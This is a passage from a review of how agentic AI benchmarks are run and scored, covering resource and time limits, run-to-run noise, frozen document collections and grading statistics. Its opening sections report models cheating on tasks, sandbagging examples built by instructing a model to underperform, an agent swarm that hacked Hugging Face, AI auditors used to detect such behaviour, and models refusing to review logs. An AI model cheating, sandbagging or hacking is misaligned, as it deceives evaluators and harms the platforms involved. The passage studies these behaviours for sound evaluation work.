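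The middle row has the same ratio of false alarms to catches as the OpenTools figures. The bottom row uses the rate at which o3 read later code in CAISI's SWE-bench runs. At that rate, people would have to check about 14 flags to find one real case. That number will rise if models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

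Hall and Thompson conclude that current AI auditors can't be relied on to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. These estimates are less reliable when misbehaviour is rare. An evaluator can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the share of flagged runs, but this requires a precise false-alarm rate. A rate of 5% measured on 1,014 harmless runs has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the false-alarm rate were actually 6%, an evaluator who assumed 5% would estimate that 1.5% of runs involved cheating when the true share was 0.4%. An AI auditor can therefore show whether cheating is widespread, but can't measure a cheating rate below about 1%.

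Evaluators who want to correct a score can save work by checking only the runs that passed. They can't do this for a safety assessment, where failed attempts also matter. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before drawing conclusions about its effect.

The 98% detection rate may also be too high for cheating in general. METR found its examples partly through keyword searches and unusual scores, which favour conspicuous cases. With at most 103 unprompted examples, the true rate could easily be as low as 93%, even for cheating of the same kind. The sandbagging examples are even less natural, because METR told a model to underperform and then edited any mention of the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that good results on MALT are not enough evidence that an auditor will detect real risks.

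### The cost of reading

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheaper than running more evaluations. This is clearly true for short conversations, which Im's judges graded for three cents or less each, but it may not be true for long runs. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a swarm of agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on model calls to analyse the evidence. That is about $300 per transcript, although the evidence also included 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board.

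METR warned that its AI analysts could have made errors nobody had caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A more expensive model isn't always an option, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs in Hall and Thompson's test. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one trajectory at a time miss violations that only become apparent when several are compared.

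Recomputing scores and costs takes far less work than interpreting behaviour. Liu's audit took a few days and used no model calls, because a program can count ungraded runs or duplicate charges without judging what an agent was trying to do.

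## Experiments that vary machines, time limits and repetition

A log can show that a run crashed or ran out of time, but not how it would have ended on a larger machine or with another hour. To find out, researchers have to rerun the same model on the same tasks and change only the conditions. In such experiments on coding benchmarks, scores have changed by about one point to more than twenty.

### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

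In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that began after the company found that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were ending up to 6% of its tasks. The cause was the way its servers enforced each task's memory and processor limits.

Each run takes place in a container, an isolated environment that receives a share of a machine's resources. The software that manages containers reserves a guaranteed allocation for each one and shuts it down if its usage reaches a kill threshold. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount per task, and Anthropic had used that amount for both the allocation and the threshold. A run that briefly exceeded its memory allocation therefore ended at once, even if the agent was close to a solution. The service behind the official leaderboard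 let runs exceed their allocation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with one Claude model under six settings, from this strict version to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points overall.

Most of the drop in errors came before most of the rise in success. At three times the recommended resources, the error rate had fallen to 2.1%, but the success rate had risen by only about 2 points, which is within the noise. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 of those points. The rest must come from agents that used the extra resources to do things they could not do before, such as installing large packages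 or running tests that need a lot of memory.

In `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Which strategy works depends on the memory limit. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages, which works with a generous limit. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory. Changing the limit can therefore change which model looks better at statistics.

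The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten runs each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic found the Terminal-Bench effect in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the allocation and the kill threshold for each task. The threshold should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the allocation meets this condition. But having fewer runs makes the condition easier to meet, because it increases the noise. An evaluator would do better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then collect enough runs to rule out a larger one.

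Missing software can matter as much as memory. Z.ai changed the environments of all 89 tasks to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. One change installed a system package whose absence had been crashing the agent. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reports that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Installing the package would not have helped a scaffold that never used it.

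### Time limits and slow scaffolds

In September 2025, a submission from OpenBlock Labs qualified for first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. It had allowed its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a 5-minute limit. The maintainers withdrew the score, arguing in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) that an agent may do better with more time. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again, so the extra time had not decided the ranking.

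Extra time can matter much more when comparing scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. The gap closed when they raised the limits to as much as 32 times the standard. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5.

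The longer runs suggest that Codex mainly makes GPT-5.4 faster at command-line work, although a reader who saw only the standard scores would conclude that it makes the model much better at it. Speed is a real advantage, but a user who can leave an agent running overnight may not care about it.

At the standard time limits, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, but each scaffold ran different models, so these figures don't isolate the scaffold's effect. Smaller open models such as Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but levelled off below the leaders.

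Some of the lost time has nothing to do with the agent. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon Web Services, reports log evidence of two such causes. Slow or failed responses from the model's servers used up time the agent needed, and tasks running on the same machine shared its network bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task requires. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, but they did not measure the effect.

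### Thirteen models with and without limits

Gupta and colleagues ran 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2 in a single scaffold, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. They summarise the gain from removing the limits as roughly 5 to 10 points, but the gains for individual models ranged from 0.7 to 11.9 points, with an average of 5.6. The table shows six of the 13 models.

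| Model | Success with limits | Success without limits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 leads Claude Opus 4.6 with the time limits and trails it without them. GPT-5.2 trails its coding version, GPT-5.2-codex, by 6 points with the limits and leads it by about 1 point without them. The 95% intervals are about 4 points either way even after five runs, so the data do not firmly establish either reversal, but they do show that the limits affect some models far more than others. The two weakest models gained least from removing the limits, presumably because they would have failed most tasks however much time they had.

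Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out, and Gupta and colleagues name five. All five are among the 28 tasks that maintainers repaired for version 2.1, and three of those repairs added memory. Part of the gain therefore probably reflects allowances that were too small for the tasks, rather than agents being too slow for a fair limit.

### Runs that the infrastructure ended

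Evaluators must also decide how to count runs that the infrastructure cut short. Gupta and colleagues counted every such run as a failure, so that no model could benefit from having fewer runs counted. Buchanan and colleagues left these runs out when they analysed why agents fail. They kept only passes, wrong answers and timeouts, which removed about 27% of the runs. Their list of causes goes beyond out-of-memory crashes to include login errors, interruptions at the model's provider and environments that took too long to start.

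With losses that large, the rule for counting lost runs can affect the success rate more than the choice of agent does. Suppose that 27 of 100 runs are lost and 44 of the other 73 succeed. Leaving out the lost runs gives a success rate of 60%, and counting them as failures gives 44%. If the lost runs had finished, the rate would have been between 44% and 71%.

Leaving out lost runs is fair only if the losses are unrelated to how the run was going. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway, so dropping them would remove mostly failures and raise the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, excludes runs interrupted by outside services but keeps those in which the agent itself used too much memory. *TerminalWorld* (2026), whose error rates were 2.5 to 5.5%, reports the success rate both with and without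 the lost runs, so readers can see how much the choice affects the result.

Evaluations differ in how they treat runs that time out. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, the grader still checked what timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, counts a run that exceeds its time limit as a timeout even if it has produced a submission.

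### Running the same evaluation again

Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same set-up. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.) The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

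Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Rounding in a model's arithmetic depends on details such as how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change a word. In one example, two runs on a bug in Django began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, and later broke the program by inserting the new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, and fixed the bug.

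Lowering the temperature can also change the agent under test. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-Preview (a model, unrelated to the benchmark DeepSWE) succeeded on 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Small differences between runs can grow larger on long tasks. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

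Short tasks can be much more stable. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested function calling, where a model only has to turn one request into the right tool calls. They ran two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash ten times on 150 questions at temperature 0. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the questions changed between right and wrong across runs, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs was at most 1.1 points.

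Chen and colleagues then reworded the requests in four harmless ways, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools. They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating the run. That ratio is misleading because it divides the spread of differences on single questions by the spread of averages over 150 questions, and averages always vary less. Their appendix also gives the spread on single questions for repeated runs. By that measure, rewording caused about as much variation as repetition for the larger Llama model, less than twice as much for Gemini, and four to five times as much for the smaller Llama.

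Rewording therefore mattered more than repetition for two of the three models. But most of the changes cancelled out, and no model's average score differed by more than 2 points between wordings. The audit covers single requests, so its low run-to-run variation does not carry over to agents that take dozens of steps.

### A lead of two points

Suppose that one agent beats another by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified after one run each, and that both scores have the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the difference is

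√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points

The 95% interval around the lead therefore runs from about −2.2 to +6.2 points. Two equally good agents would finish at least 2 points apart in about 35% of such comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8

or nine runs per agent, the number that Bjarnason and colleagues also give. For a difference of 1 point, the number is 36.

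Few evaluators run that many. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) runs each model once per task and describes this as common practice, because repeating a benchmark for dozens of models costs too much. The noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so do the leads between top agents. Gupta and colleagues measured Claude Opus 5 at 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and at that level the run-to-run standard deviation can't exceed about 0.8 points.

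Repeated runs also don't make up for a small number of tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the variance of a score as

(B + W/R) / N

where N is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs per task, B measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and W is the average run-to-run variance on a single task. Only W shrinks with more runs. For an agent that succeeds on about 34% of the 500 tasks with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.1 points with one run and still 1.5 with an unlimited number. This applies when the evaluator wants to generalise to similar tasks. If two agents attempt the same tasks, part of B cancels out in the comparison. On a small benchmark even a single task is worth a lot. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so one task is worth 1.5 points.

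A difference in machines biases the comparison between agents, and extra runs would not remove that bias. If the leading agent had five times as much memory, the 1.54-point difference that Anthropic measured on SWE-bench could explain most of a 2-point lead. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### Whether limits belong in the test

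Anthropic considers it legitimate to test agents under tight limits, which reward efficient code, and under generous ones, which reward agents that make good use of resources. It objects to reporting a single score without specifying the limits.

Treating a limit as part of the task is easiest to justify when the agent controls what the limit restricts. An agent chooses which packages to install and how many approaches to try, so its memory use partly reflects its skill. It does not control how quickly its provider's servers respond or how many other runs share the machine. Whether it finishes within a time limit depends on both its choices and these outside conditions. Even *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, cautions that its times reflect how the providers' services were performing that day.

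An agent also has to know its time limit to plan around it. Terminal-Bench's maintainers told each agent how long it had in version 3.0. If an agent doesn't know the limit, a timeout partly measures whether its usual pace happens to suit the task.

Another approach is to vary the limit and report all the results. *TML-Bench* gives agents 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds for the same task, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities. Buchanan and colleagues likewise regard any single limit as arbitrary. When they repaired tasks with insufficient resources, they required only that the reference solution and the tests have at least 1.5 times the resources they need, and otherwise kept the limits close to what the task's author intended.

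Terminal-Bench has since tried to keep resource limits from affecting scores. Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents were failing some tasks in version 3.0 because the resource limits were too low for the work. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing a level that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. The maintainers required new runs instead of re-grading the old ones because a change in resources can alter what an agent does.

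A limit that leaves most scores unchanged can still restrict one model. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time. Terminal-Bench (2026) sets no limits on time or resources for its Challenges, which are large single projects such as speeding up the Rust compiler.

The right time limit depends on who will use the score. In a safety assessment, a tight limit could hide a dangerous ability, just as an overly strict test could. A company choosing a coding assistant needs a limit close to the time it would allow in practice, because a fix that takes 32 times as long may be useless.

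## Frozen document collections and the effect of how agents reach them

An evaluator can give every run the same memory and time limit, but can't stop the live web from changing. Pages change or vanish, search engines reorder their results, and websites block some programs but not others. If one agent beats another on a task that needs the web, the cause may be its model, its search tool or which pages it happened to reach that day.

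*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested how many of 102 known scientific articles AI tools could find. Three online assistants found 40, 16 and 7, and two coding agents found 42 and 15. Some publishers and search services limit automated access, so tools given the same prompt faced different barriers. The tools found far more once they had the subscriptions a researcher has. The study therefore doesn't attribute the differences in results to the models alone.

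Access can also fail partway through an experiment. In *MagTrace* (2026), which tests agents on the literature about magnetic materials, seven runs lost their connection to the repository they were searching, and the researchers had to repeat them. Agents on the live web can also find leaked answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, warns that its live BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the harness differed between models. It tests its smaller models on a version of the benchmark in which every model searches the same documents.

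### What has to stay the same

A frozen corpus is a fixed, versioned document collection that every agent in a study searches in place of the live web. If the search tool is also fixed, differences in score come from the agents. Researchers can instead fix the agent and vary the access structure, which is how the agent reaches the documents, such as keyword search, vector search, a file tree with shell commands, an outline or a wiki. To isolate the effect of the access structure, they have to keep the documents, questions, model, scaffold, budget and grader the same.

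Several less obvious things also need to be held fixed, including the index, the data structure that a search tool consults instead of reading every document. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four features of a question-answering system on a set of public documents, but the index also held a few internal documents, probably left over from an earlier study. Two of the 24 questions had reference answers that came from the internal documents, and responses to three others cited them. One feature showed a significant effect only when the two questions with those reference answers were excluded. Comparing the index's contents with the declared collection would have caught the problem.

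The number and length of search results also affect what an agent can learn from each search. *AtlasNav* (2026) compares a navigation map with a simpler workspace and matches the average amount of text each first shows the agent, at 8,293 and 8,352 bytes. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) applies the same limits to every search: 20 documents retrieved, 10 kept after reranking and 10 passages extracted. It also limits each agent to 50 decisions, but this doesn't equalize the amount of searching. One kind of agent writes small programs, so it can run several searches that build on one another in a single decision, while the other kind must wait until its next decision to act on a result.

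Tool descriptions are harder to standardise, because each access structure needs its own. *TreeFlex* (2026) tells its agent that "full questions beat keywords", which is sensible advice for the vector search it uses but would handicap an agent that had only keyword search. Evaluators can still make the descriptions equally helpful and publish them.

Scaffolds often change along with the access structure. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) compares several ways of searching the same documents with the same model and limits, but it runs each rival system in its official implementation, so prompts and other scaffold details may account for part of any difference. *Follow the Entities* (2026) comes closer to isolating the access structure. Its terminal-based agent can always read the original files, and the researchers add different sets of navigation pages, such as document summaries,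 a wiki or a map of the people and things mentioned.

Two controls help to interpret the scores. A closed-book run, in which the agent gets no documents, shows how much it can answer from memory. An oracle run, in which it gets the right documents at the start, shows how well it does without having to search. A placebo can provide a third check. Adding section headings to passages might improve search just by adding words, so *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) also swaps the headings between documents without changing the text. If the wrong headings help as much as the right ones, the gain doesn't come from the documents' structure.

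### How BrowseComp-Plus separates search from the agent

Each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions comes with a short answer but no list of the pages that support it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a frozen version in *BrowseComp-Plus* by giving OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asking it to find web pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 failed to do this and another 137 because at least one page failed to download, which left 1,005.

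Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the passages that supported each clue and confirmed that a person could answer the whole question from the documents. When evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

The collection also needed documents that look relevant but don't contain the answer. To find them, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each search. Removing duplicates left 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the final answer.

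Chen and colleagues then gave the same agents two different search tools. One used BM25, a keyword method that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The other used vector search, in which a model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each text into a list of numbers and the tool looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. Each search returned five results, cut to their first 512 tokens. A judge, GPT-4.1, compared the agents' final answers with the stored ones.

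| Agent's model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with vector search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
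| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

Vector search helped every agent, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than both Claude models and GPT-4.1 with BM25, but lower than all three with vector search. It leads Sonnet 4 by almost 5 points with BM25 and trails it by 8 with vector search, and with 830 questions neither gap is likely to be sampling noise. Which agent scores higher can therefore depend on the search tool, even when the documents are identical. With vector search, the best agents also answered more questions with slightly fewer searches. GPT-5, for example, averaged 21.7 searches per question, down from 23.2 with BM25.

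In the oracle run, which supplied all the evidence documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators checked the remaining 6.5% and confirmed that the documents supported an answer. With vector search, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence or not picking it out among distracting results. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% in the oracle run, 10 points behind GPT-4.1, but trailed it by 25 points when both had to search. Qwen3-32B made less than one search per question on average. A closed-book or oracle test alone would not have revealed this weakness.

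The 512-token limit also lowered scores. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contained the answer in its first 512 tokens, so an agent could retrieve the right document without seeing the answer. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points, because it rarely used the tool.

Later users of BrowseComp-Plus have changed these settings. *Jais 3* gives its models a document reader and up to 100 turns. *HybridResearcher* (2026) also provides a reader, uses a different search system and allows its Qwen models 300 turns. Scores from these papers are based on the same questions and documents but different test setups.

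### Shell commands instead of an index

Most search tools return a short ranked list, and the agent can't see anything below the cut-off unless it changes its query. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the search tool with ordinary shell commands that agents could run on the raw files. The most important is `grep`, which finds every line containing a given string or pattern. An agent can look for a name, keep only the matches that also contain a certain year, and read a few lines around each one.

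On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with a vector index and 80.0% with shell commands, while the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The vector-index run used the benchmark's official scaffold and the shell run used Claude Code, so the 11-point gain includes any effect of the scaffold.

Smaller experiments with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 of the questions give some idea of how much the scaffold matters. In a minimal scaffold, an agent that could only read files and use `grep` scored 61%, and one with the full shell scored 73%. Apart from sampling noise, this difference comes from the tools. An agent with a vector index scored 45%, but it ran in the official scaffold. Li and colleagues also varied how the minimal scaffold trims old tool results, and the full-shell score ranged from 69% to 77%. Even the lowest of these scores is 24 points above the index agent's, so trimming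 probably doesn't explain the shell's advantage over the index, though differences in prompts or other parts of the scaffold could explain some of it.

The shell agent outperformed the index agent despite finding fewer of the right documents. On the 100 questions, it came across 28% of the gold documents on average, compared with 57% for the index agent. On the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 solved 176 questions with the shell that it did not solve with the index. The index agent had retrieved at least one gold document for 142 of those questions, and every gold document for 59. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell's main benefit is letting an agent examine a document closely once it has found it.

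Short search results might produce the same pattern. If the index agent saw only the opening of each document, as in the benchmark's default setting, some of its 59 failures may have occurred because the answer came later in the document. Giving the agent a document-reading tool would then close part of the gap without any shell commands.

Direct access to files also gives the agent a new way to cheat, since the shell can open any file on the machine. Li and colleagues blocked the directory that held the benchmark's data so that the agent could not read the answers.

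The advantage also depends on collection size. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, the Claude Code agent's accuracy on a 100-question subset fell by 13.6 points, and its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. With 400,000 documents it scored 37.5%, and 20 runs hit the limit on tool calls. A `grep` for a common phrase returns more irrelevant lines as the collection grows, while a ranked list stays the same length. The 11-point gain therefore applies to a collection of about 100,000 documents and may reverse in a much larger one.

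### `grep` and vector search in four scaffolds

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) varied both the scaffold and the search method. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether an agent can answer questions about a user's past conversations. Five models ran in Chronos, a scaffold the researchers built, and in each model developer's own command-line scaffold. The scaffolds either put search results directly into the conversation or saved them to a file for the agent to open. The table shows two of the models.

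| Search method and delivery of results | Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in Chronos | GPT-5.4 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep`, in conversation | 93.1% | 76.7% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Vector, in conversation | 83.6% | 75.0% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| `grep`, in file | 80.2% | 68.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% |
| Vector, in file | 81.9% | 79.3% | 75.0% | 67.2% |

When search results appeared directly in the conversation, `grep` beat vector search for all ten pairs of model and scaffold, by between 2 and 23 points. Vector search won for five of the ten when the results were in a file instead. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 38 points lower with `grep` when it had to open a file to see the results and nothing else changed. The scaffold and the way results are delivered therefore interact, so a finding that `grep` is better holds only for a particular delivery method.

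The questions probably favour `grep` too, because many LongMemEval answers are exact dates, counts or names that appear word for word in the conversation. `grep` finds nothing if the agent guesses the wrong word. Vector search can find a paraphrase, but it also returns passages that merely share the topic. Sen and colleagues expect different results for material such as scientific abstracts, where the answer is rarely a literal match.

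Some details weaken the comparison. In Chronos, every run starts with the top 15 results of a vector search, including the runs labelled as `grep` only. More seriously, a second experiment appears to repeat a condition from the first, with complete conversation histories and results in the conversation, but its scores are different. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code gets 55.2% with `grep` in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. In the second, vector search beats `grep` for five of the nine pairs that can be compared. Some of the second experiment's scores, such as 89.3%, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 116. These discrepancies are large enough to cast doubt on most of the gaps between `grep` and vector search, although the 38-point fall in Codex is larger than any of them.

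Newer models may depend less on their scaffold. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on 100 coding tasks and found that the scaffold hardly affected accuracy. A bare scaffold with a shell and no system prompt was about as accurate as Claude Code or Codex, which often cost twice as much. The experiment didn't vary how agents reached documents, so it doesn't rule out interactions like the one in Codex.

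### Folders, file names and summaries

The way files are organized and named can affect how many searches an agent needs to find information. Park and colleagues tested this with OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about a large document collection. They stored the same files either in a single folder or in a tree ten levels deep, with descriptive names or random identifiers. Agents averaged 3 to 6 search turns per run with one folder and descriptive names, and 7 to 16 with the deep tree and random names. If an evaluation limits the number of turns, a poor layout could make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to answer the question.

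*Librarian Agents* (2026) rearranged 49 file collections without changing their contents and asked 435 questions about them. Putting every file in one folder increased the tokens used for navigation by about half but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.7% compared with 55.9%. Shuffling material into the wrong places reduced accuracy to 51.7%. The standard errors are almost 3 points, so the effect on token use is much clearer than the effect on accuracy. The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether one folder is easier to search, probably because a folder tree helps only if its names describe what is inside.

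In *TILES* (2026), a test of business-software tasks, an agent searched only one topic at a time. On one task it scored about 6 out of 100 because a broad finance document outranked the notes it needed. Moving the notes to a separate topic raised the score to about 72. The researchers corrected how the agent reached the documents for this task and two others, reran all three, and reported the new scores. They had picked out these tasks because the agent did badly on them, so the corrections could only help the agent in its comparison with ordinary retrieval. Freezing how a collection is organised before the first run avoids this bias.

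The most tightly controlled of these experiments is by Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*. Cochran published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then made four versions of a private 709-page wiki and used a program to confirm that the text of every page was identical byte for byte. The original had one long index. The later versions moved news of recent changes out of the index, then added a one-line summary to each page, and finally added a keyword search tool that returned those summaries.

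Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40 questions twice with each version under three sets of rules, for a total of 960 runs. Under the first set, it could read pages but not search the whole wiki freely. Under the second, it could also use general file searches. Under the third, it started with the index or search results already in its prompt. Cochran had expected the new version to save money by sparing the agent from reading the 150-kilobyte index. But in a pilot, the agent never opened the index. It guessed where a page was from the question and went straight there.

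The final version still cost 30% less than the original when the agent could only read pages and use the search tool, 34% less with general file searches, and 58% less when the prompt included the index or search results. Agents also cited 4.2 pages per answer instead of 6.1. These results contradict Cochran's prediction that costs would fall only in the last case, and suggest that summaries and search helped the agent be more selective about pages.

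The results on quality are less certain. A GPT-5 judge gave the original 6.30 out of 8 and the final version 6.32. Cochran had planned to revise the grading and repeat it if the judge's agreement with a human rater fell below a kappa of 0.60. Kappa was 0.23, but Cochran, who was also the human rater, kept the grades and reported the failure. Kappa was low partly because most answers got top marks for correctness. But the judge and Cochran also often disagreed on citations and conciseness, where the final version gained. On correctness and completeness together, the final version lost 0.18 points out of 4 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.33), so the similar totals may hide a small loss of accuracy.

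Some systems give agents a compiled outline instead of a wiki. *RIT-RAG* (2026) builds a tree from each document's table of contents, or creates one if the document has none. Its simplest baseline retrieves five passages and makes a single model call, so the two methods differ in the number of steps as well as the structure. Comparison with its agentic baseline, which can search repeatedly, is a fairer test of whether the outline helps.

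Companies that sell such systems have the same difficulty explaining their results. *Beyond the Document* (2026) reports a success rate of 92% for a company's own packages of compiled facts and 77% for ordinary retrieval from largely the same material, but acknowledges that the gain might come from the product's retrieval algorithm rather than the way it organises the facts. A separate comparison in the study tested the instructions alone, without any added documents. They raised the share of out-of-scope questions that the model declined from 17% to 99%, but did not help it answer more of the in-scope questions.

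### How a judge can erase the difference

When two access structures face the same questions, only the questions that one solves and the other fails reveal a difference. Let b be the number solved only with structure A and c the number solved only with structure B. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, uses

chi-square = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A chi-square value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose an agent attempts 200 questions and solves 30 only with A and 14 only with B. The gap is 16 questions, or 8 points, and chi-square is 16²/44 = 5.8. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points, so A appears to be better.

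Now suppose that A leads the agent to write its answers in a different format, perhaps with file names and quoted lines, and that the judge wrongly rejects 10 of the 30. The count becomes 20 against 14, the gap shrinks to 3 points, chi-square falls to 6²/34 = 1.1, and the interval includes zero. The documents, questions and model are the same, but the judge's differential error has hidden the effect. Even four wrong rejections would have brought chi-square below 3.84.

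*Ground Truth First* (2026), a comparison of memory systems for agents, notes that using the same judge for both structures doesn't prevent such errors. Cochran's judge may have had this problem, since it graded long answers more strictly than the human rater did and the access structures produced answers of different lengths.

The results of Li and colleagues are much less sensitive to the judge. Sonnet 4.6 solved 176 questions only with the shell and 76 only with the index, for a chi-square of 39.7. At least 74 of the 176 would have to be wrongly accepted answers before the difference stopped being significant. The counts imply a gap of 12 points rather than the reported 11, and the paper's figures don't explain the discrepancy. The test shows that the two agents differ, but it can't separate the effect of the shell from that of the scaffold. Each agent ran each question only once, so some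 of the 176 and the 76 also reflect random variation between runs.

### Answers from memory and ageing collections

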